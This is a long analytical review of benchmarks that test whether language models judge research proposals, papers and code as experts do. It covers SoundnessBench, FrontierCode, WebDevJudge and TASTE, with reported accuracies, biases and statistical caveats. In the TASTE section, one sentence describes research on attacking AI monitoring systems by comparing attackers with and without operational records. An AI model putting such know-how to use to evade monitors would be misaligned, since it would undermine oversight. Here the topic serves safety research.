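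The pitches contain such cues. In a side experiment, the prompt described the tiers using well-known journal lists, and frontier models named journals and matched pitches to them by style and topic. Gong and colleagues left this prompt out of the main comparison for that reason. Even with this prompt, the frontier models performed much worse than the fine-tuned ones, but fine-tuning gives a model thousands of examples from which it could learn the same matching.

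Results from other fields also suggest that the models learned something specific to their own field. Models trained on management pitches averaged only 32% to 38% in seven other social sciences. Models trained on each field's own journals did much better, with top scores ranging from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. A general sense of good research should transfer better. The sociology list includes tourism and hospitality journals, and the "limited" tier is partly meant for journals that don't fit the field well. A model could therefore raise its score by rating certain topics lower.

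Gong and colleagues also shortened the pitches to 40–60 words. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 still scored 49.2%, so it wasn't relying only on the details of the longer text. But the shortened pitches still had the same topics, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%.

Even a perfect judge of ideas wouldn't score 100% on this test. A good idea can end up in a minor journal because the study was badly done, and the pitch leaves out most of the evidence of that.

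### Reviewers' scores for soundness

Reviewers' scores measure a paper's quality more directly than its journal's rank does. At the machine-learning conference ICLR, reviewers score each paper's soundness separately from its overall merit. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 35,209 ICLR submissions from 2022 to 2026. They kept papers whose reviewers were reasonably confident and agreed with one another, and dropped those with middling scores. The final set has 1,099 papers, 641 with high soundness and 458 with low. A language model extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. The judge then had to decide whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis.

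Twelve models did this with two prompts. The standard prompt asked for an assessment, and the strict one told the model to answer "low" unless the proposal was clearly strong. The table shows the percentage of each group that the models identified correctly and the balanced accuracy calculated from those two percentages.

| Model and prompt | Low soundness | High soundness | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
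| GPT-5.4, standard | 64.6 | 74.6 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 28.2 | 97.2 | 62.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 72.2 | 66.4 | 69.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 37.2 | 94.8 | 66.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, strict | 94.4 | 18.8 | 56.6 |
| Average of 12 models, standard | 26.0 | 91.8 | 58.9 |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 80.1 | 36.2 | 58.2 |

With the standard prompt, the models approved 74% of the proposals that reviewers had found unsound, which Ho and colleagues call an optimism bias. The strict prompt produced the opposite bias but left average balanced accuracy almost unchanged. On average, changing the prompt moved the models' threshold for approval without making them any better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The effect varied widely between models, however. The strict prompt helped Claude Opus 4.6 but made GPT-5.4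 reject every proposal.

The label's main weakness is that the reviewers read whole papers, including the results, while the models saw only a plan. To check how much this matters, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound, so the reviewers' extra information doesn't fully explain the models' optimism.

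The published percentages imply that the researchers agreed with the conference reviewers on 260 of the 327 proposals (80%, with a kappa of 0.53). The researchers confirmed 191 of the reviewers' 208 "low" labels but only 69 of their 119 "high" ones, so the "low" labels are more trustworthy. Good results may have persuaded the reviewers that a design was sound when the plan alone wouldn't have.

By the same counts, the researchers had a balanced accuracy of 75% against the reviewers' labels. With the standard prompt, the models averaged 59% on these 327 proposals, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached about 69%. So people with relevant expertise and the same limited information did better than any of the models, though the best model was only about six points behind. Only one researcher read each proposal, so it is unknown how often two would have agreed.

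### Citations

Citations are the easiest proxy label to collect, and probably the worst of those considered here. *TastyBench*, an early research update, ranks a test set of 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by *citation velocity*, the rate at which each paper gained citations over its first 15 months. A judge model compares short summaries of the papers in pairs, and its choices determine each paper's Elo rating. The judge's score is the correlation between the Elo ranking and the citation ranking.

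Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly at this with all three prompts. Longer summaries of the methods hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.525 when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, but those sections often discuss the results. The researchers conclude that frontier models don't have superhuman "research taste", but they suspect that citations are a flawed measure of it.

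Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, because a paper can gather them when its topic becomes fashionable or when other people find its code convenient. *TastyBench* also had no human baseline, and human experts might have done no better. In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence followed up papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2014. They found that reviewers' scores had almost no relation to later citations among the accepted papers, but some relation among the rejected ones. Reviewers may be able to spot weak work without being able to predict which good papers will become popular. *TastyBench* included only papers with at least 20 citations, so it mostly tests the ability to predict popularity, which is the harder of the two.

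Citations can also serve as training data. Tong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model called Scientific Judge on 700,000 pairs of papers, treating the more cited paper in each pair as the better one. Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate and depend on the prestige of the journal and the authors' networks. Reviewers also can't see future citations when they decide whether an idea deserves attention. If such a model predicts citations well, the text of a paper contains clues to its popularity, but those clues might reflect its quality or just what is in fashion. Using journals' decisions instead avoids the delay but is still affected by prestige.

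### Constructed levels against proxy labels

When researchers construct the quality levels, they know what caused the difference between two answers. They can also change one part of that difference, as Yang and colleagues did with length. With citation counts, researchers can't find out how many citations a paper would have received if its authors were less famous.

However, constructed work may not fail the way real work does. A language model writing an "intermediate" legal answer still has all the knowledge it uses for an "excellent" one, whereas a beginner, like the one who recommended encrypting passwords, makes mistakes because they lack knowledge. The weaker answers in JudgmentBench are also nearly always shorter, so a judge that favors longer answers would do very well on the legal questions, even though it would get the password question wrong. Finally, the six qualities in the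 legal prompts rise and fall together, while a real brief can be thorough but badly argued.

Proxy labels avoid these problems because they come with real work by people of differing skill. But scores based on them are hard to interpret. If a model rates an article from a minor journal "exceptional", its rating may be wrong, or the article may really be good. A model that assigns an article to the right journal tier may have recognised its quality or only its topic.

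Adding a known flaw to real work gives some of the benefits of both. Ho and colleagues took 100 proposals with high soundness scores and inserted severe mismatches between the hypothesis and the experiments. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals but only 1% of the damaged versions. This drop is better evidence of judgment than the benchmark's main scores because the flaw was the only relevant change. It suggests that the model can recognise severely flawed research, though it remained insensitive to subtler flaws.

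None of these tests includes an expert's and a novice's attempts at the same task. Yang and colleagues considered using answers by lawyers with different levels of experience, but decided it would take too much expert labour. They also pointed out that experience alone wouldn't be enough to rank the answers, because someone would still have to measure the quality of each one.

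## Judging code as experienced developers do

Two versions of a program can pass the same tests and still differ in ways that matter to the people who maintain it. Tests rarely check whether a change is easy to read, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated files alone, but experienced reviewers do. To judge code as they do, a model has to apply their preferences as well as find bugs.

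### Writing down what maintainers want

In open-source software, a contributor proposes a change in a *pull request*, and a *maintainer*, who is responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark meant to capture those decisions. They cite experiments by the evaluator METR in which models that scored well on older benchmarks often wrote code that maintainers wouldn't accept. Their company, Cognition, built FrontierCode with more than 20 maintainers, and the benchmark covers 36 open-source repositories.

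In one task, a C++ project prints warnings from many places, and the contributor has to send them all through a new function, LOG_WARNING(). Some warnings run to several lines. The maintainer required every line to go through the function, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to the standard error stream. Both versions print the same thing, so both would pass a test of the output. But if someone later changes LOG_WARNING() to write to a file, Claude's version will send the first line of each multi-line warning to the file and the rest to the standard error stream.

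The criteria for each task cover whether the change works, breaks anything else, passes the project's build and style checks, includes tests that detect the original problem, stays within scope, and has readable, well-designed code. Programs can check most of these. For instance, the grading system runs the contributor's new tests on the old code, where they should fail. For readability and design, a language model reviews the change against a criterion the maintainer wrote. A solution scores zero if it fails any *blocker*, a criterion the maintainer would insist on before merging.

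Writing these criteria took more than 40 hours per task, or over 6,000 hours for all 150 tasks, which is about three years of full-time work for one person. Maintainers checked whether deliberately bad solutions could pass their criteria and whether unusual but valid ones would fail. They also wrote four solutions of varying quality per task to check that better solutions scored higher. Each set of criteria covers only one task in one repository. Much of what maintainers know about good code is evidently tacit, and writing it down is slow even for people who review code all the time.

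Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors on their benchmark than on SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier one. They don't report how often the model that reviews readability and design agrees with a maintainer.

Past merge decisions would be much easier to collect as labels, but they depend on more than the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests by Tsay and colleagues, which found that a contributor's history with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did. It also cites a 2026 study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, where being merged was a poor guide to the code's quality afterwards.

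### Predicting which code a developer will choose

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested whether models could predict developers' choices without criteria written for each task. They used about 500 choices from each of three settings, all between options written by language models. In code completion, a programmer saw two suggestions in an editor and inserted one. In code editing, the programmer highlighted some code, described a change and chose between two rewrites. In chat, a user asked a coding question on a public website and voted for one of two replies.

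The 13 judges were seven general-purpose models, four models trained for judging, and two *reward models*, which score each answer separately. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders. In the table, "steady" is accuracy on the pairs where the judge made the same choice both times. "All" is accuracy on every pair and appears to count a changed choice as an error.

| Judge | Completions: steady | All | Edits: steady | All | Chat: steady | All |
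|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 38.8 | 64.5 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.7 | 41.0 | 52.0 | 28.6 | 65.2 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5 | 62.7 | 54.2 | 53.4 | 40.8 | 62.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 62.2 | 51.4 | 53.8 | 41.6 | 65.6 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 38.6 | 54.1 | 34.6 | 63.6 | 49.0 |
| Skywork Critic (trained judge) | 63.3 | 48.6 | 56.1 | 32.0 | 61.9 | 51.6 |
| Atla Selene 1 70B (trained judge) | 62.0 | 46.0 | 54.4 | 30.4 | 67.4 | 24.4 |
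| GRM-Gemma-2B (reward model) | 60.8 | 60.8 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| Majority of human annotators | – | 83.3 | – | 66.7 | – | 70.0 |

The paper's main finding, that the best judges beat random guessing by only 6 to 18 percentage points, is based on the "steady" figures. These probably overstate the judges' accuracy, because they leave out the pairs on which a judge contradicted itself. On edits, even the steady figures are barely distinguishable from guessing. Skywork Critic scored 56.1% on roughly 285 pairs, and if 13 judges all guessed at random on that many pairs, the best of them would score at least that high about one time in five.

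The human figures are uncertain because they come from only 30 examples per setting. On edits, the annotators matched the user in 20 of 30 examples (66.7%), and the true rate could plausibly be from 49% to 81%. Since the annotators also missed some of the user's choices, some of the models' errors on edits may reflect personal taste that nobody could predict.

The users' experience is also unknown. Anyone could install the editor extension or vote on the website, so some users may have been beginners. The study is good evidence that models are poor at predicting the choices of people who use coding tools, but weaker evidence about experts' choices.

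To find out why models and users disagreed, Mittal and colleagues drew up ten criteria for each setting, partly from three engineers' explanations of their own preferences and partly from differences that GPT-4o found between the answers. GPT-5.1 then marked which answer in each pair did better on each criterion. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when answer B does better on criterion *i*, −1 when answer A does, and 0 when they are equal, and *p* is the probability of choosing B, then the model of a judge's choices is

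log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ β<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>

Each β is the weight of one criterion. Mittal and colleagues estimated one set of weights for the users and one for each judge, then compared the sets.

For completions, the judges gave too much weight to whether code matched its intended function and logic, and too little to whether it was explicit and clear. GPT-5's weight on function was 0.574 higher than the users', so when two completions differed only in that respect, its odds of choosing the better one were about 1.8 times the users'. For edits, the judges again tended to give clarity too little weight, although Skywork Critic gave it too much. In chat, they overvalued explanations of the code and undervalued creative solutions that used detailed knowledge of the problem.

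In one example, the programmer needed a function that counts, for each day, how many days in a row a share price had been no higher than it was that day. One completion handled every day in the same loop. The other set the first day's answer separately and started the loop on the second day. Five of the eight judges with steady verdicts chose the first version, which is more compact, but the programmer chose the second, in which the starting case is easier to see.

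These weights are rough. Mittal and colleagues made 390 comparisons (13 judges on 30 criteria) and found 35 significant, but about 20 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. They also treat the users' weights as exact when testing individual judges, although those weights are estimates from the same few hundred choices.

Some differences between the models' judgments and programmers' choices don't count against the models. A programmer may insert a completion mid-task without checking that it works, so a model that gives more weight to whether the code works could be right when the programmer is wrong. It is harder to excuse the models for neglecting clarity. But the programmer also knows the team's habits and the rest of the project, and the model is not given most of that information.

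### Web applications, with and without shared criteria

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used annotators with software-engineering backgrounds, so its labels are closer to expert judgment. The benchmark has 654 pairs of web applications that models built for requests such as "build a book review page". The annotators ran both applications in each pair and chose a winner or declared a tie.

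At first they often disagreed. The team then gave them a tree of yes-or-no checks for each request, covering what the user wanted, how the page looked and how it behaved when used. The table shows their percentage agreement in these early trials, on 100 pairs without the checks and 50 with them.

| Comparison | Ties counted | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, no checks | 65.0 | 91.3 |
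| Annotators and the original user, no checks | 53.0 | 77.4 |
| Annotators with checks written by people | 92.0 | 95.5 |
| Annotators with checks written by a model | 90.0 | 95.1 |

Even without the checks, the annotators nearly always agreed on the winner when both named one. They mostly disagreed about whether there was a winner, and the checks removed most of that disagreement. In the final dataset, which used model-written checks, agreement was 89.7% on a sample. Part of the increase may come from two people following the same list, whether or not the list covers everything that makes an application good.

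The best model, GPT-4.1, matched the expert labels on 70.3% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4 on 70.2%. People making the same comparison matched the labels on 84.6%. Always giving the most common label would match 42%, so the models' choices reflected some of what the annotators valued. When GPT-4.1 scored each application separately, its agreement fell to 60.9%.

The yes-or-no checks helped the models much less than they helped the annotators. In pairwise comparisons, models asked only which application was better did about as well as models given detailed criteria. A lack of criteria therefore doesn't explain most of the gap.

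Part of the explanation is that the models and the annotators had different evidence. The annotators could interact with the software, whereas the models had the source code and usually a screenshot of the opening page. Removing the screenshot lowered GPT-4.1's score by less than one point, while removing the code lowered it by almost ten. In a separate test with 502 checks of whether a feature worked, GPT-4.1, given only the code, passed 90% of the working features. But 28% of the features it passed didn't work, because code that looks relevant can still fail when it runs.

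Letting a model use the application didn't solve the problem. An AI agent that operates web pages was right 82% of the time when it passed a feature, but it passed only 70% of the working features because it sometimes got lost or misread the page. Its overall accuracy was 75.1%, the same as GPT-4.1's. A full judging system built around this agent agreed with the experts on only 60.6% of pairs.

The models also made errors by reading requirements too literally. One request called for a row of stars to rate a "Demonstration". The application had the row but labelled it "Presentation". A human evaluator accepted this, but the models rejected it, even though they had been told that the exact wording didn't matter.

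### Understanding the same code as professionals

A judge that can't follow a piece of code can hardly assess its design. In *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) examined whether models and people understand the same code. The human data came from an earlier study in which 63 students and professional developers read Java code and answered questions about it. Participants said they understood the code in 69.5% of cases, but got at least half the questions right in only 50.2%.

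Rong and colleagues measured the models' understanding in four ways. First, they asked the models the same questions. For the other three measures, they had the models summarize the code repeatedly and checked whether the summaries were consistent with one another, whether they resembled a stronger model's summary, and whether a stronger model judged them correct. On all four measures, the models' results generally matched professionals' results best and undergraduates' worst.

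Most of this pattern may have a dull explanation. When the measure was similarity to a stronger model's summary, seven of the nine models had identical F1 scores: 59.2 for undergraduates, 65.4 for master's students, 76.9 for PhD students and 86.4 for professionals. A program that labelled every piece of code "understood" would get an F1 score of

F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

where *q* is the share of the code that the group really understood. The four scores would follow if the groups understood 42%, 49%, 62% and 76% of it. The models could then match professionals better just because professionals understand more, without finding the same code difficult.

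A fairer measure is AUC, which is 0.5 when a model's results don't separate the code people understood from the code they didn't, and 1 when they separate it perfectly. AUC stayed near 0.5 for undergraduates and master's students, but peaked between 0.59 and 0.71 for professionals, depending on the model. These peaks are somewhat optimistic because they are the best values over many possible cut-offs, but they suggest that the models weakly resemble professionals. Telling the models to act as a student or a senior engineer made no reliable difference.

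The result doesn't directly measure taste. A model can interpret both versions of the LOG_WARNING() change perfectly without preferring either. The model also wasn't asked who wrote the code, so its resemblance to professional readers doesn't mean that it can recognise code written by professionals.

### When reviewers know who wrote the code

Experts' verdicts are also an imperfect standard. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained deliberate bugs. For each review, the researchers randomly described the code's author as a Level 1 (the most junior grade) or Principal engineer, and stated whether the author had used AI.

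The engineers rated the code lower for quality, readability and security when it was labeled as a junior developer's work, by about 0.15 standard deviations on average. This difference is too small to notice in a single review, but nothing in the code could have caused it. Senior and junior reviewers showed similar bias. The junior label didn't change how many comments they left or whether they would recommend hiring the author, and the AI label had no detectable effect on any measure.

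The two job titles were far apart in seniority, so closer titles would probably produce a smaller difference. An earlier study of university students, by Yabesi and colleagues, found no effect of seniority on ratings of code quality. Butler and colleagues suggest that professionals are more used to treating rank as a sign of skill than students are.

If a benchmark takes its labels from ordinary code reviews, some of this bias will end up in the "correct" answers. A model could then score higher by favouring senior authors than by ignoring who wrote the code.

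No published experiment seems to have given models identical code under junior and senior job titles. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It added a comment suggesting that the author was inexperienced, such as "I'm new to coding", to correct and incorrect solutions to beginner-level programming problems. The model acting as judge had to decide whether the code was correct. The table averages the results over C++, Python, Java and JavaScript.

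| Judge | Correct code accepted | With novice comment | Incorrect code rejected | With novice comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.2% | 80.7% | 60.4% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.3% | 75.9% | 66.0% | 69.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 52.5% | 79.4% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.8% | 51.0% | 78.7% | 79.9% |

The comment made three of the four judges more likely to reject code, whether it was good or bad. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy hardly changed (73.3% without the comment and 73.5% with it), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Comments implying that the author was an expert had smaller and less consistent effects. These are all old models, and newer ones may behave differently.

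This suspicion may not be a mistake, since beginners do write more bugs. But it will make the judge unfair to beginners whose code is right, just as always picking the expert's answer would.

Other cues about the source of code also affect models. In *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), model judges' choices shifted when a note said that one of two solutions followed a standard expert handbook, even though the code was unchanged. In *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026), models approved 70.6% of women's submissions and 62.9% of men's. The women's and men's code was about equally correct on average but not identical, so factors other than gender could explain part of the gap.

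Reading a judge's explanation is unlikely to reveal such a bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that models judging general text favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled simply as human, but the judges' explanations almost never mentioned the label. It is more reliable to change the label on the same work and see whether the verdict changes.

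## Judging research proposals as experienced researchers do

A research proposal describes work that nobody has done yet, so no test can show whether it is good. Reviewers have to guess which questions matter and which methods will work, and they often disagree. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had researchers in natural-language processing write ideas, then review a mixture of human and model-written ones without knowing which were which. The best model judge matched the reviewers' preferences 53.3% of the time. Other human reviewers matched them only 56.1% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

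That result is weak evidence about the model's judgment, because when experts agree so rarely, even an excellent judge can't score much above 50%. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) therefore looked for pairs of proposals on which experts agree. The proposals are for AI safety research, which tries to prevent harm from AI systems.

### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, starting from 93 that people had written for Anthropic's four-month research fellowship. The model inferred questions that might have motivated the human proposals and wrote new proposals to answer them. Several rounds of selection left 45 questions with three short proposals each. One question is how to anticipate attacks that a test of an AI monitoring system didn't cover. One proposal for answering it is to compare attackers who have only read the system's specification with attackers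 who have also seen records of its operation.

The experts were ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them rated each proposal from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (the level of a full-time researcher) and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. They then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each revised their own ratings.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two *held-out* researchers, the ones in the other discussion pair. The table shows how often they agreed, excluding ties.

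| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed with one another about as often as they would by chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence afterwards. That figure comes from 65 comparisons and is the highest of six, so some of the rise may be luck. But discussion does seem to have contributed to it, because averaging the two partners' original ratings gave only 57%.

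The recordings suggest why talking might help. Of 129 disagreements, 17% arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, 6% because both found it confusing, and 9% because one didn't know of earlier work. A partner can easily correct these problems. The largest share, 23%, came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and an hour of conversation is less likely to settle those.

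For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher had strong confidence about both proposals after discussion and rated them at least two points apart. They used that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They allowed the two proposals to answer different questions, which made many more pairs available. These criteria left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

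Six researchers supplied the answers, and two of them supplied 65 of the 92. A model could therefore do badly mostly because it disagrees with those two, so it matters how often other experts would agree with them.

### How the human score of 77% came about

Estimating that is hard because in 74 of the pairs the proposals answer different questions, and often no held-out researcher rated both. Baig and colleagues therefore simulated an expert's choice. For each proposal, they randomly drew a rating from one of the two held-out researchers who had scored it, and they counted the proposal with the higher drawn rating as the expert's choice.

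Suppose the researcher who set the answer gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2. The held-out researchers gave A a 3 and a 4, and gave B a 2 and a 4. Of the four possible draws, A scores higher in two (3 against 2, and 4 against 2), B scores higher in one (3 against 4), and one is a tie, which doesn't count. The simulated expert therefore agrees with the answer in two of the three draws that count.

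On the benchmark, the simulated expert agreed with held-out researchers 77% of the time over 85 pairs of proposals. Another seven pairs produced only ties. Baig and colleagues think the 77% is slightly too low, because when different researchers rate the two proposals, a harsh rater's 3 may be higher praise than a generous rater's 4. Their summary also gives a more conventional figure of 83%, which covers only the 50 of the 92 pairs where the same held-out researcher had rated both proposals.

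Other features of the method push the estimate up. The team justified its filters by showing that they raised agreement, then estimated human performance from the same ratings, so any chance agreement that made a filter look effective also raised the 77% estimate. The estimate also depends on which pairs the team dropped. When the team made most of those choices at random, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%.

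The 77% also applies only to unusually clear pairs. On an ordinary pair of these proposals, a model that agreed with a researcher 53% of the time would do as well as another researcher.

### What the models scored

Nineteen models judged the pairs, most at their highest reasoning setting. Each was given every pair in both orders, with and without the motivating questions, and the team averaged the probabilities into one verdict. The prompt included the researchers' rubric and asked the model to predict one researcher's preference. The table shows ten of the models, and its last three columns split the results by whether the two proposals answered different questions or the same one.

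| Model | All 92 pairs | Different questions, shown | Same question, shown | Same question, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% | 57% | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56% | 44% | 56% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
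| GPT-5.6-sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 51% | 31% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% | 56% |

Newer and more capable models weren't reliably better. Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, beat Opus 5, a much stronger one from July 2026.

Fable 5 scored higher with more reasoning, rising from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. When it rated each proposal separately, its score rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both settings.

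The ranking of the models also changed with the prompt. Opus 5 scored 62% when asked for its own opinion instead of a researcher's. Kimi K3 scored 66% when the prompt included the rubric and examples of the researchers' earlier ratings, but Opus 5 scored only 41% with the same additions. Models given examples often relied on crude rules about each person's tastes. For example, one explanation described a researcher as a "conservative scorer" who marks down projects that rely heavily on synthetic data.

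### How much 92 pairs can show

Fable 5's 60% is about 55 correct answers out of 92. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) = 0.051

or about five percentage points. The 95% interval is roughly twice that in each direction, so it runs from 50% to 70%. At the bottom of that range Fable 5 would be guessing, and at the top it would be close to the human estimate.

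Fable 5's score is weak evidence of skill because 19 models took the test. A model that guessed every answer would get 55 or more right about 4% of the time. If all 19 had guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one scored as well as Fable 5.

The pairs aren't independent either. Four proposals appear ten times each, in 40 different pairs, and a model that overrates one of them may get several of its ten pairs wrong for the same reason. Let *r* be the correlation between a model's results on two pairs that share one of these four proposals, and treat the other 52 pairs as independent. With *p* as the model's accuracy, the variance of the number of correct answers is then

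p(1 − p) × [52 + 40(1 + 9r)]

If *r* is 0, the bracket equals 92, as before. If *r* is 0.3 (a value chosen only for illustration), the bracket equals 200. The standard error then grows by a factor of √(200/92), or about 1.5, and the interval for Fable 5 widens to 45–75%.

The repeated proposals affect some models' scores. Without the 40 pairs that contain them, Haiku 4.5 falls from 56% to 40%. On the remaining 52 pairs, Fable 5, the best model, scores 62%, and the estimate for the experts drops to about 70%. An eight-point gap on 52 pairs could be due to chance. The experts are probably better than Fable 5 at this task, but the size of their lead is very uncertain.

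Low scores can also be due to chance. On 92 independent pairs, guessing would rarely produce a score below about 40%, so even Gemini 3.1 Pro's 41% is compatible with guessing. A score well below that would suggest that the model's preferences tended to be the opposite of the researchers', and that reversing its verdicts would improve them.

### What the models valued

On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, many models tended to prefer the opposite proposal from the researchers. Fable 5 got 31% of these pairs right when it could see the question, compared with 82% for held-out researchers. Under the rubric, reviewers were supposed to consider only the merits of the idea and ignore how well it answered the question. The models had the same rubric, but their explanations relied mainly on fit with the question in 42% of their judgments on these pairs, compared with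 5% for pairs with different questions.

Hiding the question raised the average score of five leading models by 17 points on these 18 pairs. With only 18 pairs, any single model's percentage on them means very little. Fable 5's score on the other pairs fell from 69% to 61%, so hiding the question isn't a general remedy.

Another experiment suggests a broader problem. Five models separately rated which proposal in each pair was more important, which was newer, and which a two-person team could more easily complete. The table shows the correlations, averaged over the five models, between those ratings and the choices made by the models and by the researchers.

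| Models' rating of | Correlation with models' choices | Correlation with researchers' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Novelty | −0.02 | 0.40 |
| Ease of completion | −0.36 | −0.38 |

The models mostly chose the proposal they rated more important, but their importance ratings barely matched the researchers' preferences. Their novelty ratings matched those preferences much better, yet had almost no influence on their choices. A correlation of 0.40 would mean 70% agreement if both sets of choices were binary and evenly split, so a judge that just picked the more novel proposal might have beaten every model's main score. That rule comes from looking at the answers afterwards, and the repeated proposals could exaggerate how well it works. Still, the models' ratings seem to have picked up something the researchers cared about that had too little influence on the models'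 choices.

The way the team made the proposals may also have made the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals per question, and only three reached the researchers, after model graders had removed most of the rest. By then, the proposals that a language model would consider weak were probably gone, and those left differed in ways that models had already failed to act on. This may partly explain why models did better at comparing management pitches from different journal tiers, and why GPT-5.4 easily caught the severe flaws that researchers planted in SoundnessBench.

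### Objections to the labels and the comparison

The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. That isn't long to decide whether an experiment would work, especially outside one's own specialism. The agreement with held-out researchers is some evidence that the ratings weren't careless, because careless ratings would agree only by chance. But people in a hurry can also agree because they make the same mistakes, such as favouring proposals that are easy to follow.

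In a small trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals in a real selection round for the fellowship without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. The team attributes this partly to the limits of quick review and partly to the models' ability to write good proposals. With only two proposals, which the team had picked from 40, the trial can't show how much each factor contributed.

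The models had no web search. This could matter because the rubric penalised ideas that merely repeated well-known published work, and a model's training may not include the latest papers. However, the models' novelty ratings matched the researchers' choices fairly well, so lack of access to the literature is unlikely to be the main reason for the models' low scores.

A more serious objection is that the researchers could discuss the proposals and the models couldn't. The team has replied that a capable reasoning model can already use its thinking time to weigh both sides, so raising its effort setting is a better test than making it imitate a conversation. The team also accepts that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. This distinction matters because individual researchers' first impressions agreed so poorly. Nobody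 has tested whether several models would do better after discussing the proposals with each other.

Finally, the labels record what researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the projects to see which succeeded. A model that predicted success better than these ten people would lose points wherever its predictions differed from their preferences. Baig and colleagues argue that preferences are still a useful target, since a model that predicted them well could give researchers the kind of feedback they now get from colleagues. That is a reasonable case for using the benchmark to test whether a model can stand in for a reviewer, though the benchmark still can't show whether the reviewer is right.

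Some studies use outcomes instead of preferences as the standard. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores models on the results of the experiments they choose. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but were much worse at anticipating the specific approaches. Publication is an imperfect standard too, because a good idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss.

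### Physics proposals by people and by models

A language model wrote every proposal in TASTE, so the benchmark can't show how model judges treat human work. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues compared human and model proposals in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*. Experts supplied the title, background and goal for eight research projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and so did each of the mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, making 32 plans in all.

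Four faculty members or senior postdoctoral researchers reviewed the plans without knowing who had written them. They scored each plan from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, resources and feasibility, and guessed whether its author was a person or a model. Newer models did the same with the same rubric.

| Reviewer | Score for human plans | Score for model plans | Human plans identified | Model plans identified |
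|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 3.52 | 3.51 | 72% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 | 100% | 100% |
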